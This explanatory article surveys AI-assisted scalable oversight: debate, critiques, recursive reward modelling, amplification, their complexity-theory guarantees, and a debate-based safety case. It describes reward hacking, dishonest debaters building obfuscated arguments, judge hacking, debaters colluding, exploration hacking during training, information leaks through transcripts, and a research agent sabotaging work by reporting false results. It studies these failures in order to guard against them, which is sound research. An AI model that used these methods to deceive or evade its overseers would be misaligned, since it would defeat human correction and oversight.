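# Does AI-assisted oversight stop working as models become more capable?

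## How oversight comes to depend on capable assistants

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Most proposals use other AI systems to help. For example, one model writes an answer, a second model (often a copy of the first) points out its flaws, and a person who could have done neither decides whether to accept it. Human control over strong AI then depends on help from strong AI, and that help may not remain useful as all the models involved improve.

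The term "scalable oversight" has carried two meanings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated it as a problem of limited attention. The owner of an office-cleaning robot cannot inspect every job thoroughly, so they must save careful checks for some jobs and rely on easily collected signals for the rest. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to ability, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More hours of work can fix a shortage of attention, but an overseer who lacks the ability may still reach the wrong verdict.

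### Why training needs an evaluator

Training pushes a model toward outputs that score well, so something has to supply the scores. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the scores can come from. A short program can determine who won a game of Go. No simple program can judge whether a car is driving well, but a person watching it can. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, involve too much for any one person to judge what the system is doing. These tasks could in principle be scored by waiting for results, but Christiano and colleagues estimated that each data point on the design of a public transit system would come with a ten-year delay.

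Where people can judge a model's outputs, developers commonly train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases this approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave everyday examples: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people choose sensibly between phones they could not build. One exception is a bare "yes" to a hard question, which may be no easier to check than to produce, although Leike and colleagues thought that also asking for an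 explanation usually makes evaluation the easier task again.

The overseer is the person or model whose judgement decides whether an output is accepted or rewarded, and is usually called the judge in debates and reward-based training. The overseen model is the one whose outputs the overseer checks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between players of unequal capability. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseen model and the overseer.

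When that gap is wide, the overseer may be unable to tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct. Training rewards whatever the overseer approves, so both answers earn the same reward, and the model drifts toward whichever is easier to produce. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, so that it seemed to be grasping. Language models face a similar pressure, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), because people prefer fluent, agreeable and confident text even when it dulls their scepticism, and training on their preferences favours more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. This can happen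 without any intention to deceive. As Irving and Askell pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a system that learned from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

In the 2023 talk, Leike showed a diagram in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can tackle rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing somewhere near the point where the two lines cross. AI assistance is an attempt to help people reliably evaluate harder tasks.

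### Methods that put AI to work on the checking

An assistant is an AI system that helps the overseer by criticising an output, arguing about it, breaking the task into parts or gathering evidence. The simplest kind writes critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to take a question and an answer and write a short comment naming a flaw in the answer. The overseer then only has to check whether the comment is right, which is less work than finding the flaw. In one example, the task was to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique it is set in a video game. A reader can confirm this from the last words of the passage, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve". The same model learned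 both to answer and to criticise, so the critic should be able to recognise any mistake the answerer could. But the critic is only useful as an assistant if it can also explain the flaw to a person.

Critiques can be wrong as well, and a wrong critique may need a critique of its own. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this chain of critiques into a zero-sum game. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that said the most useful true things. If the question is where to go on holiday, the first agent might propose Alaska and the second Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passport services in advance or hear every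 consideration for and against both places. Each agent picks the line of argument it expects to win with, so the one debate the judge sees is evidence about all the arguments the agents did not pursue. Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings, though *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that some debate protocols have formal guarantees under idealised assumptions.

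Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds up assistance in stages. Developers first train an agent, A₁, on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps people judge the outputs of a more capable agent, A₂, which in turn helps them judge A₃, and so on. A user training a model to write fantasy novels, for instance, would otherwise have to read and assess an entire novel for every piece of feedback. Assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop let the user judge faster, and each of those jobs is narrower than writing the book. Leike and colleagues identified two weak points in the scheme. The assistants' tasks must together cover every aspect of the evaluation, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Small mistakes in one agent may also lead to larger mistakes in the next,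 and they left open whether training could reduce such errors or would compound them. The same concern applies to nested oversight, a chain in which each model that has passed its checks oversees the next, stronger one.

In Christiano and colleagues' version of amplification, a human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, hands each to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies. To compare two transit designs, separate copies might estimate the costs, forecast ridership and look for risks, while the expert decides how much each consideration should count. The model is then trained to produce these joint answers in one step. The improved model helps the expert reach better answers in the next round, and the cycle repeats, which is why the full name is iterated amplification. The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies to do better than one copy alone.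 They don't have to do so efficiently, because ten copies that together do 10% better than one still give the model something to learn from. However, people may not be able to break up most real tasks this way, and BlueDot Impact gives that difficulty as the reason little safety research was still pursuing direct decomposition by early 2024.

### Why the assistant and the overseen model improve together

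In any of these set-ups, the abilities of the overseer, the assistant and the overseen model can all vary. If the overseer is a person, their ability hardly changes. Irving and Askell hoped that selection, practice and teamwork could produce unusually good judges, as they have produced unusually good forecasters, but such gains are not expected to keep pace with AI. If the overseer is a model, experimenters can choose how capable it is.

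The assistant and the overseen model, by contrast, tend to become more capable together, and often they are the same model. Debate trains an agent against copies of itself, Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to both answer and criticise, and Leike and colleagues allowed all the agents in their hierarchy to be copies of the same agent. Matching their abilities is also useful, as Irving and colleagues illustrated with AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person. When AlphaZero proposes a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy can answer with the best countermove, the first can reply, and at the end of the game the novice can count the score. A much weaker opponent would let bad moves go unpunished.

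As a model becomes more capable, its critiques catch more mistakes, but its own answers contain subtler ones, and it argues more convincingly when it is defending something false. The overseer's abilities stay roughly the same, so whether oversight improves depends on whether the model's help improves faster than the problems get harder.

Some critics think this dependence undermines the whole approach. The essay *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* calls it a chicken-and-egg problem, because people need trustworthy assistants to find out whether their AI systems are trustworthy. Leike conceded a good part of this in the 2023 talk. After a few stages of recursive reward modelling, the assistant is doing work that no person can evaluate directly, and it becomes hard to know when to trust it. Debate partly avoids the problem, because neither debater has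 to be trustworthy as long as each gains by exposing the other. This no longer works if the two debaters cooperate against the judge, which may be easier for copies of one model than for unrelated models.

### Shapes the curve could take

An AI assistant is probably no use to an overseer until it reaches some minimum level of capability. Christiano and colleagues describe this problem at the start of amplification, when the untrained model answers subquestions at random and the expert is in effect working alone. Debaters below a certain level likewise fail to think of the arguments that matter. Once an assistant is capable enough to help, the overseer's accuracy should rise as the assistant finds more real flaws and explains them more clearly.

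What happens after the climb is disputed. The curve might keep rising until it levels off. It could level off because the overseer is right nearly every time, or at a much lower accuracy because the overseer can no longer follow the arguments. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow their dispute to one small inference, but the judge still has to check it, perhaps without knowing what many of its terms mean. If the judge cannot do this reliably, better debaters will not help.

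The more worrying possibility is that oversight improves and then declines as assistants become more capable. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. It corrects a strong judge's biases and supplies extra reasoning, but it magnifies a weak judge's biases because the best strategy for a debater is then to exploit them. Debate would therefore work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They stressed that the threshold was only an intuition, that the region between success and failure could be very wide, and that the threshold could differ from question to question.

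Their threshold is for the judge's ability, but it may also depend on how capable the models are. Suppose the judge stays the same while the debaters get stronger and the questions get harder. If the ability a judge needs is fixed, a judge who meets the threshold will keep meeting it, and only the debaters' abilities limit the result. Irving and colleagues took this hopeful view from their theoretical argument, though they doubted whether people meet the threshold. If the ability needed rises with the models' capability, every judge of fixed ability eventually falls below the threshold, and the results get worse. Much of the disagreement over AI-assisted oversight is about which of these is true.

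Early data cannot easily settle whether AI-assisted oversight will stop working as models become more capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that researchers can test their techniques reliably only on models weaker than humans, and that the techniques may not carry over to stronger ones. Results that improve across the range they can test could still level off or get worse beyond it. There may also be no single point at which oversight fails, and the essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues for treating the quality of oversight as a matter of degree.

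### Two kinds of limit, and two kinds of failure

A capability limit is a level past which a method no longer helps, or makes results worse. The limit may depend on the model's absolute capability or on the gap between the model and its overseer, and telling which requires overseers of different abilities. Suppose that, on a common scale of ability, a judge at level 60 copes well with models up to level 100 but gives worse verdicts beyond that. Models above level 100 may use arguments that rely on ideas no available overseer can check, or a gap of 40 may be too large. Testing a judge at level 80 would separate the two explanations. Its verdicts should start to get worse at about 120 if the gap is what matters, but still at 100 if absolute capability matters. With human overseers alone, the two kinds of limit look identical, since every gain in the model's ability widens the gap by the same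 amount.

Nested oversight can in principle get around a limit on the capability gap between overseer and model, but not an absolute limit on capability. It does this by taking small steps, so that a level-60 overseer checks a level-80 model, which then checks a level-100 one. This works provided that errors do not accumulate along the chain.

"Stops working" is also ambiguous because the gain from assistance and the accuracy of the verdicts can change independently. The gain is the overseer's accuracy with the assistant minus the overseer's accuracy alone. A judge who is right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help gains 15 points. A better judge who scores 78% alone and 80% with help gains only 2 points, although the verdicts are more accurate. On harder questions, the first judge might score 50% alone and 65% with help. The gain is still 15 points, but 35% of the verdicts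 are now wrong, up from 25%. The assistant does harm only when the assisted score is lower than the unassisted one.

Because raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare, many studies report a fraction instead. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced performance gap recovered, or PGR, for weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The same calculation works for any method with a lower baseline and a ceiling:

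$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

In the original use, the baseline is the weak model's score, the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and the result is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels. With a baseline of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a result of 70%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. PGR is 0 if the method closed none of the gap between baseline and ceiling, and 1 if it closed all of it.

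PGR is invalid when the baseline beats the ceiling, according to *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), and when the two are close, a single point of noise can change it widely. PGR can also rise while the remaining shortfall grows. If a stronger model raises the ceiling in the example from 80% to 96% and the result from 70% to 80%, PGR rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, but the shortfall grows from 10 points to 16.

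## What theory says about whether oversight can keep pace

Most of the theory of AI-assisted oversight borrows from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve or check them. Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak "verifier" can question a powerful "prover" that may be lying. In the theory of oversight, the verifier represents the human overseer and the provers represent AI systems. Theorems of this kind can show what a protocol would achieve if everyone played it as well as possible, and some protocols fail even under that assumption. The theorems cannot show how well people will judge real debates.

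### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues proved results about debate by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can settle any question in NP, the class where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. A very large sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check.

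Adding an AI system that attacks the answer extends the judge's reach again. Let q be the question and H the judge's verdict, with 1 for "yes". The claimant, which argues for "yes", can win a two-step debate if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, there must be some statement x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y. Each further step adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and covers a harder class of questions. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, and the simulation of a physical system over exponentially many steps.

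Irving and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the claimant says seven. The rules require the claimant to split its count between the two halves of the range, and the other debater, the challenger, picks the half whose count it disputes. The debate could then run as follows.

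| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes | How the claimant splits the count | Half the challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | none at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The claimant now has to defend the statement that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Putting the extra prime somewhere else wouldn't have helped the claimant, because the counts for the two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Each step halves the range, so a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could list, would take only 100 steps. The judge would still only have to add up counts and test one number.

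The judge does not have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, its two inputs and its output, which takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. More generally, they proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Reading time therefore need not become a bottleneck as models take on larger problems, if the debaters are all-powerful, as the proof assumes.

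### What the theorem takes for granted

Taken at face value, the PSPACE result implies no upper limit on the debaters' capability. The same judge can oversee debaters that are any distance ahead of it, and stronger debaters only help. But the result does imply a minimum capability. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to know which half of the range holds the false count, so it must be able to count the primes itself. A challenger that could only guess would reach the false statement one time in 16 in the small example and one time in 2¹⁰⁰ in the large one. The theorem ensures the debaters are capable enough by giving both unlimited computing power.

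It also assumes, less obviously, that training finds optimal play, that each debater cares only about winning, and that the judge is right about the small question at the end. The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence. Irving and colleagues pointed out that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. They called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect real machine learning systems to reach all of PSPACE. Later theorists have mostly studied what still holds when these assumptions fail, starting with the assumption of unlimited computing power.

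### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the aim of the earlier experiments, which was for evaluators to get correct and helpful answers from experts in fields the evaluators do not know. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win. Some gave evasive answers, or made an ambiguous statement and later chose the meaning that suited them. The researchers changed the rules to block each trick. To stop debaters from shifting their meaning, for instance, they designed cross-examination, a rule for AI debaters that lets one side question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate, which has not seen what happened since.

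However the rules were changed, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano described how to build these obfuscated arguments. The debater starts from the answer it has to defend and looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it. It then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something that happens to be true, or it has collected enough false premises to support almost any conclusion.

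A dishonest debater could support a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. Suppose 99 are true and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, yet can only say that each sub-claim has a 1% chance of being false. A judge who checks one at random will find it true 99% of the time, and would always find it true in an honest argument with 100 true sub-claims. To have a 90% chance of telling the two arguments apart, the judge would have to check 90 sub-claims, so the debate would save almost no work.

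Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography that shows more clearly why the flaw is hard to find. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number chosen to be infeasible to factor, though a quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors can split the claim into two parts, that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. A judge would probably not be fooled in this case, since factoring is known to be hard and the primality test is not. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest arguments looked much the same. In their examples of honest arguments, less than half of the argument contained around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at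 least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. For debaters restricted to polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, writes in its research agenda that theory predicts debate and similar methods will not converge to approximate honesty, because in some debate games honesty can be intractably harder than deception.

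An obfuscated debate can leave a judge unable to decide even though the debaters are equally capable and even if the judge never makes a mistake about a single step. The difficulty depends on how long the argument is compared with the computing power available to search it, and stronger debaters can search longer arguments. But the length also depends on what the judge knows. Barnes and Christiano observed that an expert may be right to be 90% confident without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts the layperson lacks. A wider gap between overseer and model therefore makes arguments longer, while greater absolute capability improves the search. The theory does not determine which effect grows faster, but if arguments lengthen faster than the search improves, debate will be able to verify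 a shrinking share of what models know.

### Protocols that get around obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem by requiring the claimant to write out its whole line of reasoning in steps that a person could check. The challenger then points to a faulty step, and a person judges only that step. In the example of the 100 sub-claims, each would need its own written justification, and the challenger could go through them until it found the one that failed.

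Where the guarantee applies, the honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work in the basic protocol grows only as T log T, so debating takes little more work than solving the problem. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is, so a person could help to train a model that drafts contracts by judging a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to human judges who give varying answers to the same question.

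The guarantee requires the model to be able to produce reasoning that careful people could check in full. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which a model can find the answer but can't feasibly write out the proof.

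*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tried to cover more of those cases by changing who has to find the flaw. In its protocol, a prover breaks its claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and claim that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

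The estimator can give each of the 100 sub-claims a 99% probability of being true. The prover has not identified the false one, so it has no good grounds for challenging any of these estimates. But the conclusion depends on every sub-claim, and 100 sub-claims at 99% each could easily include a false one, so the argument fails. The estimator can do this with about as much computing power as the prover has.

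However, an honest prover with 100 true sub-claims would also fail. To win, it needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims. If no stable argument exists, or the prover cannot find one, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and they think people should distrust any delicate argument built from imprecise judgements anyway. The first version of the main theorem contained an error because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

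The protocol still had two weaknesses. It catches dishonesty only on average over many questions, so it could fail on some of them. Also, for every dishonest strategy, some estimator beats it, but the right estimator may depend on the strategy in a complicated way, which makes training harder. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the challenger can either win by showing that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a sub-claim to dispute.

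Suppose that a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on it are sound and support it. The claimant says that two-thirds of them do, but at most half actually do. Then the claimant has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If the challenger picks a paper at random from the claimed two-thirds, it has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misdescribed one. If the claimant instead relies on a bare majority, say 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let the challenger win by pointing out that the conclusion could be overturned so easily.

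These examples can be compared by their fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. The challenger's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, ρ is 4, and in the argument that needs all 100 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100. If the debate has d levels of sub-claims, the chance of reaching a falsehood that the judge can see is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters have to run it on the order of ρᵈ times. With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρᵈ is 1,024, while an exhaustive search with 99 sub-claims at each level would have to check about 9.5 billion sub-claims.

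Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's yes-or-no answers. All earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption. The result is the clearest formal limit in this literature. The limit depends on the structure of the question and the debaters' computing power, not on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. More computing power helps, but slowly. With ρ at 4, a thousandfold increase allows about five more levels of argument. Li and colleagues conclude that going further will require protocols that use something about how people judge, not only their verdicts.

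### Errors that add up in amplification

The case for amplification is an argument by induction. It starts with a person whose judgement is trustworthy on small questions. The first assumption is that a trustworthy person, helped by several copies of a trustworthy model, gives trustworthy answers to slightly harder questions. The second is that the next model learns to give those answers without losing reliability in training. If both are true, the next model is trustworthy too, and developers can repeat the step as often as they like. If the induction holds, there is no limit on capability or on the gap between the person and the final model, because every step is small.

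The trouble is that real reliability is never perfect. If each step is right 99% of the time, a result that depends on 100 independent steps, all of which must be right, is correct with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Raising reliability to 99.9% per step raises the chance that a 100-step chain works to about 90%, but over 1,000 steps the chance falls to 37%. At any fixed reliability below 100%, it approaches zero as steps are added. A chain from a person to a very capable model needs more steps as the capability gap between them grows, so compounding error limits how large a gap the chain can cover, even when every step is small. Smaller steps may be more reliable, but the chain then needs more of them.

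The 37% figure assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake, so it isn't a forecast. If three copies of the model answer each subquestion and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.03%, and the result over 100 steps is right about 97% of the time. A modest amount of checking can therefore nearly eliminate the problem, but copies of one model probably don't err independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, the result is still right only 37% of the time.

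Irving describes amplification and debate as two shortcuts through the same enormous computation, which could in principle follow every branch of a question down to its smallest parts. Safety then depends on whether the full computation would still give safe answers when its parts contain small errors, and on whether the shortcut reaches one of those answers. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for the shortcut, and Barnes and Christiano expected them to limit amplification as well as debate. A better shortcut may not fix systematic human bias, because that bias affects the full computation.

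### When judges err in predictable ways

Repetition averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people make in the same direction. Experiments have measured several such biases in human judges. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with limits on attention and expertise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that much alignment research has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so errors could go undetected even if no AI system were trying to hide them.

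In debate, even rare errors by the judge can be dangerous, because the debaters choose what the judge has to decide. A UK AISI essay, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters bring them. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, all of one unusual kind. A dishonest debater that has learned which kind could steer every debate toward it, and the judge would then be wrong almost every time, despite the 1% error rate on ordinary questions.

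The essay proposes a rule to guard against this. One debater, the claimant, tries to convince a human judge that a statement is true. The other, the challenger, may replace the judge's answers with any it likes on a small share of questions, ε. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the claimant can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such share of the questions. But the protection depends on measuring ε against the right set of questions. If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, and the debaters have moved to unusual ones that make up less than 1% of that set, the challenger can replace every answer that matters to the debate.

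One commenter on the essay saw the same danger for honest claimants, since the answers relevant to any dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Another asked how anyone could measure ε on questions whose true answers nobody knows. The replies acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that teams of experts with more time could check some of the judgements. Failing that, developers might raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly.

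Of these arguments, systematic judge error gives the best theoretical reason to expect oversight to get worse, rather than level off, as models improve. Stronger debaters get better at finding the judge's blind spots, which stay the same. When a model learns in training to exploit them, researchers call it judge hacking. The problem comes from the gap in ability between debaters and judge, since a better judge would have fewer blind spots. Honest debaters also improve, however, and can look for arguments that avoid the judge's weaknesses. Their success depends on whether the truth can be supported by an argument the judge can follow.

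A possible remedy is to use several judges. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If jurors err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three jurors and 87% with seven. But if a shared bias lowers each juror's chance of being right on a question to 40%, a majority of seven is right only 29% of the time, and a larger jury would do worse.

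The errors of AI models on a jury are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly jurors' errors are correlated in juries made of a single model, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the jurors always err together. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent.

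Carro and colleagues tested juries of model judges after giving the judges true or false beliefs about a topic. Increasing the jury from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy, from 51% to 48%, when the seven judges were copies of one model, but raised it from 58% to 64% when the judges were varied. This was partly because judges in the minority changed their answers differently. In the uniform juries of seven, they abandoned correct answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%), while in the varied juries they abandoned wrong answers more often (27.8%) than correct ones (11.1%). The varied judges differed in both their underlying model and the character they had to play, so it is unclear which of these helped.

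In a list of research problems, UK AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident judges would improve on simple pooling. Confidence-weighted voting was the best method that Carro and colleagues tried, for both people and models, although the gain for models could have been due to chance. A good jury, like a better judge, widens the capability gap that oversight can tolerate. But it cannot correct a bias that all its members share, and training a debater against the jury rewards the debater for exploiting such a bias.

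### Assistants with aims of their own

Debate stops protecting the judge if the two debaters cooperate and don't point out each other's errors. Zero-sum rewards are supposed to prevent this, since one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Training should normally stop debaters from conspiring to hide a flaw. Sooner or later one of them mentions it and wins, and training makes that debater more likely to do so again. This only works if a debater sometimes mentions the flaw. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, the model might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about.

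A model can only do this deliberately if it understands that it is in training and can predict what the training would reinforce. A weak model can do neither. The limit would therefore depend on absolute capability, so a method that had worked well could fail once models gained these abilities, even if the overseers had improved just as quickly. The theory does not imply that models able to do this will do it. But the guarantees for debate assume that the debaters are trying to win, and this assumption is easier to defend for models that cannot deliberately do otherwise.

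Honest debaters may also pursue aims that the judge never sees. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and make only true statements, yet still leak information through the transcript. Deciding which side is right does not prevent such leaks.

A single AI system would have no opponent to collude with. Theorists turned to competing debaters because the classic theorems about single provers do not hold when a computation relies on black-box human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless gives efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult such judgements. Li and colleagues note that results of this kind need extra conditions, for instance that the outcome would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. These results also have little bearing on everyday use, where a person questions one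 model and then decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares everyday use to consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer, and observes that the formal guarantees give the human a different role.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. They propose training the agent through debate to be honest. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case this way, and their four main claims show which parts are missing.

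The sketch first has to show that training has come close to the best possible play. A theorem that an honest debater has a winning strategy does not show that training will find it, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory for this kind of reason. Exploration hacking, in which a model holds back during training, makes this harder to show. Buhl and colleagues had no reliable test for it, but one of their ideas is to freeze the suspected debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

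The next claim is that a system that plays debate this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases. Most of the theory concerns this claim. The protocol has to defeat obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate for that. Enough of the relevant questions must also have stable arguments, because the protocol returns no answer on the rest, which is safe but not very useful. Finally, human judgements must be reliable on the questions that debaters put to people. Mathematics alone cannot guarantee this, and stronger debaters will test it more severely.

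The third claim is that an error rate that is low at the end of training will stay low during use. It might not, because new tasks can differ from the old ones and a model might have behaved well only while developers were training it. To support the claim, the developers would continue to put the agent's answers and actions through debate and retrain it on the results.

Finally, the setting has to tolerate the errors that remain. An error rate of 1% over 10,000 decisions means 100 mistakes, which may be acceptable if each does little harm, but not if a single one could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues therefore sketch a setting in which the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It would work for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, send back something like a research paper, and have its environment reset. A second copy would advise the developers but could not run code.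 These systems could affect the world only through persuasion and the results they report. The sketch assumes that they are not extremely superhuman. A much more capable system could do far more damage in the same two ways, so even a finished safety case of this kind would hold only up to some level of absolute capability.

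## A scaling law for oversight, fitted to games between models

None of these theorems predicts how often a particular overseer would succeed against a particular model. Engels and colleagues tried to make such predictions from data. Between February and April 2025, they had 14 language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it, and measured how the results varied with the capability of the models on each side. The overseen model always tries to make oversight fail, so the results describe a bad case for overseeing a stronger model.

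### Elo ratings

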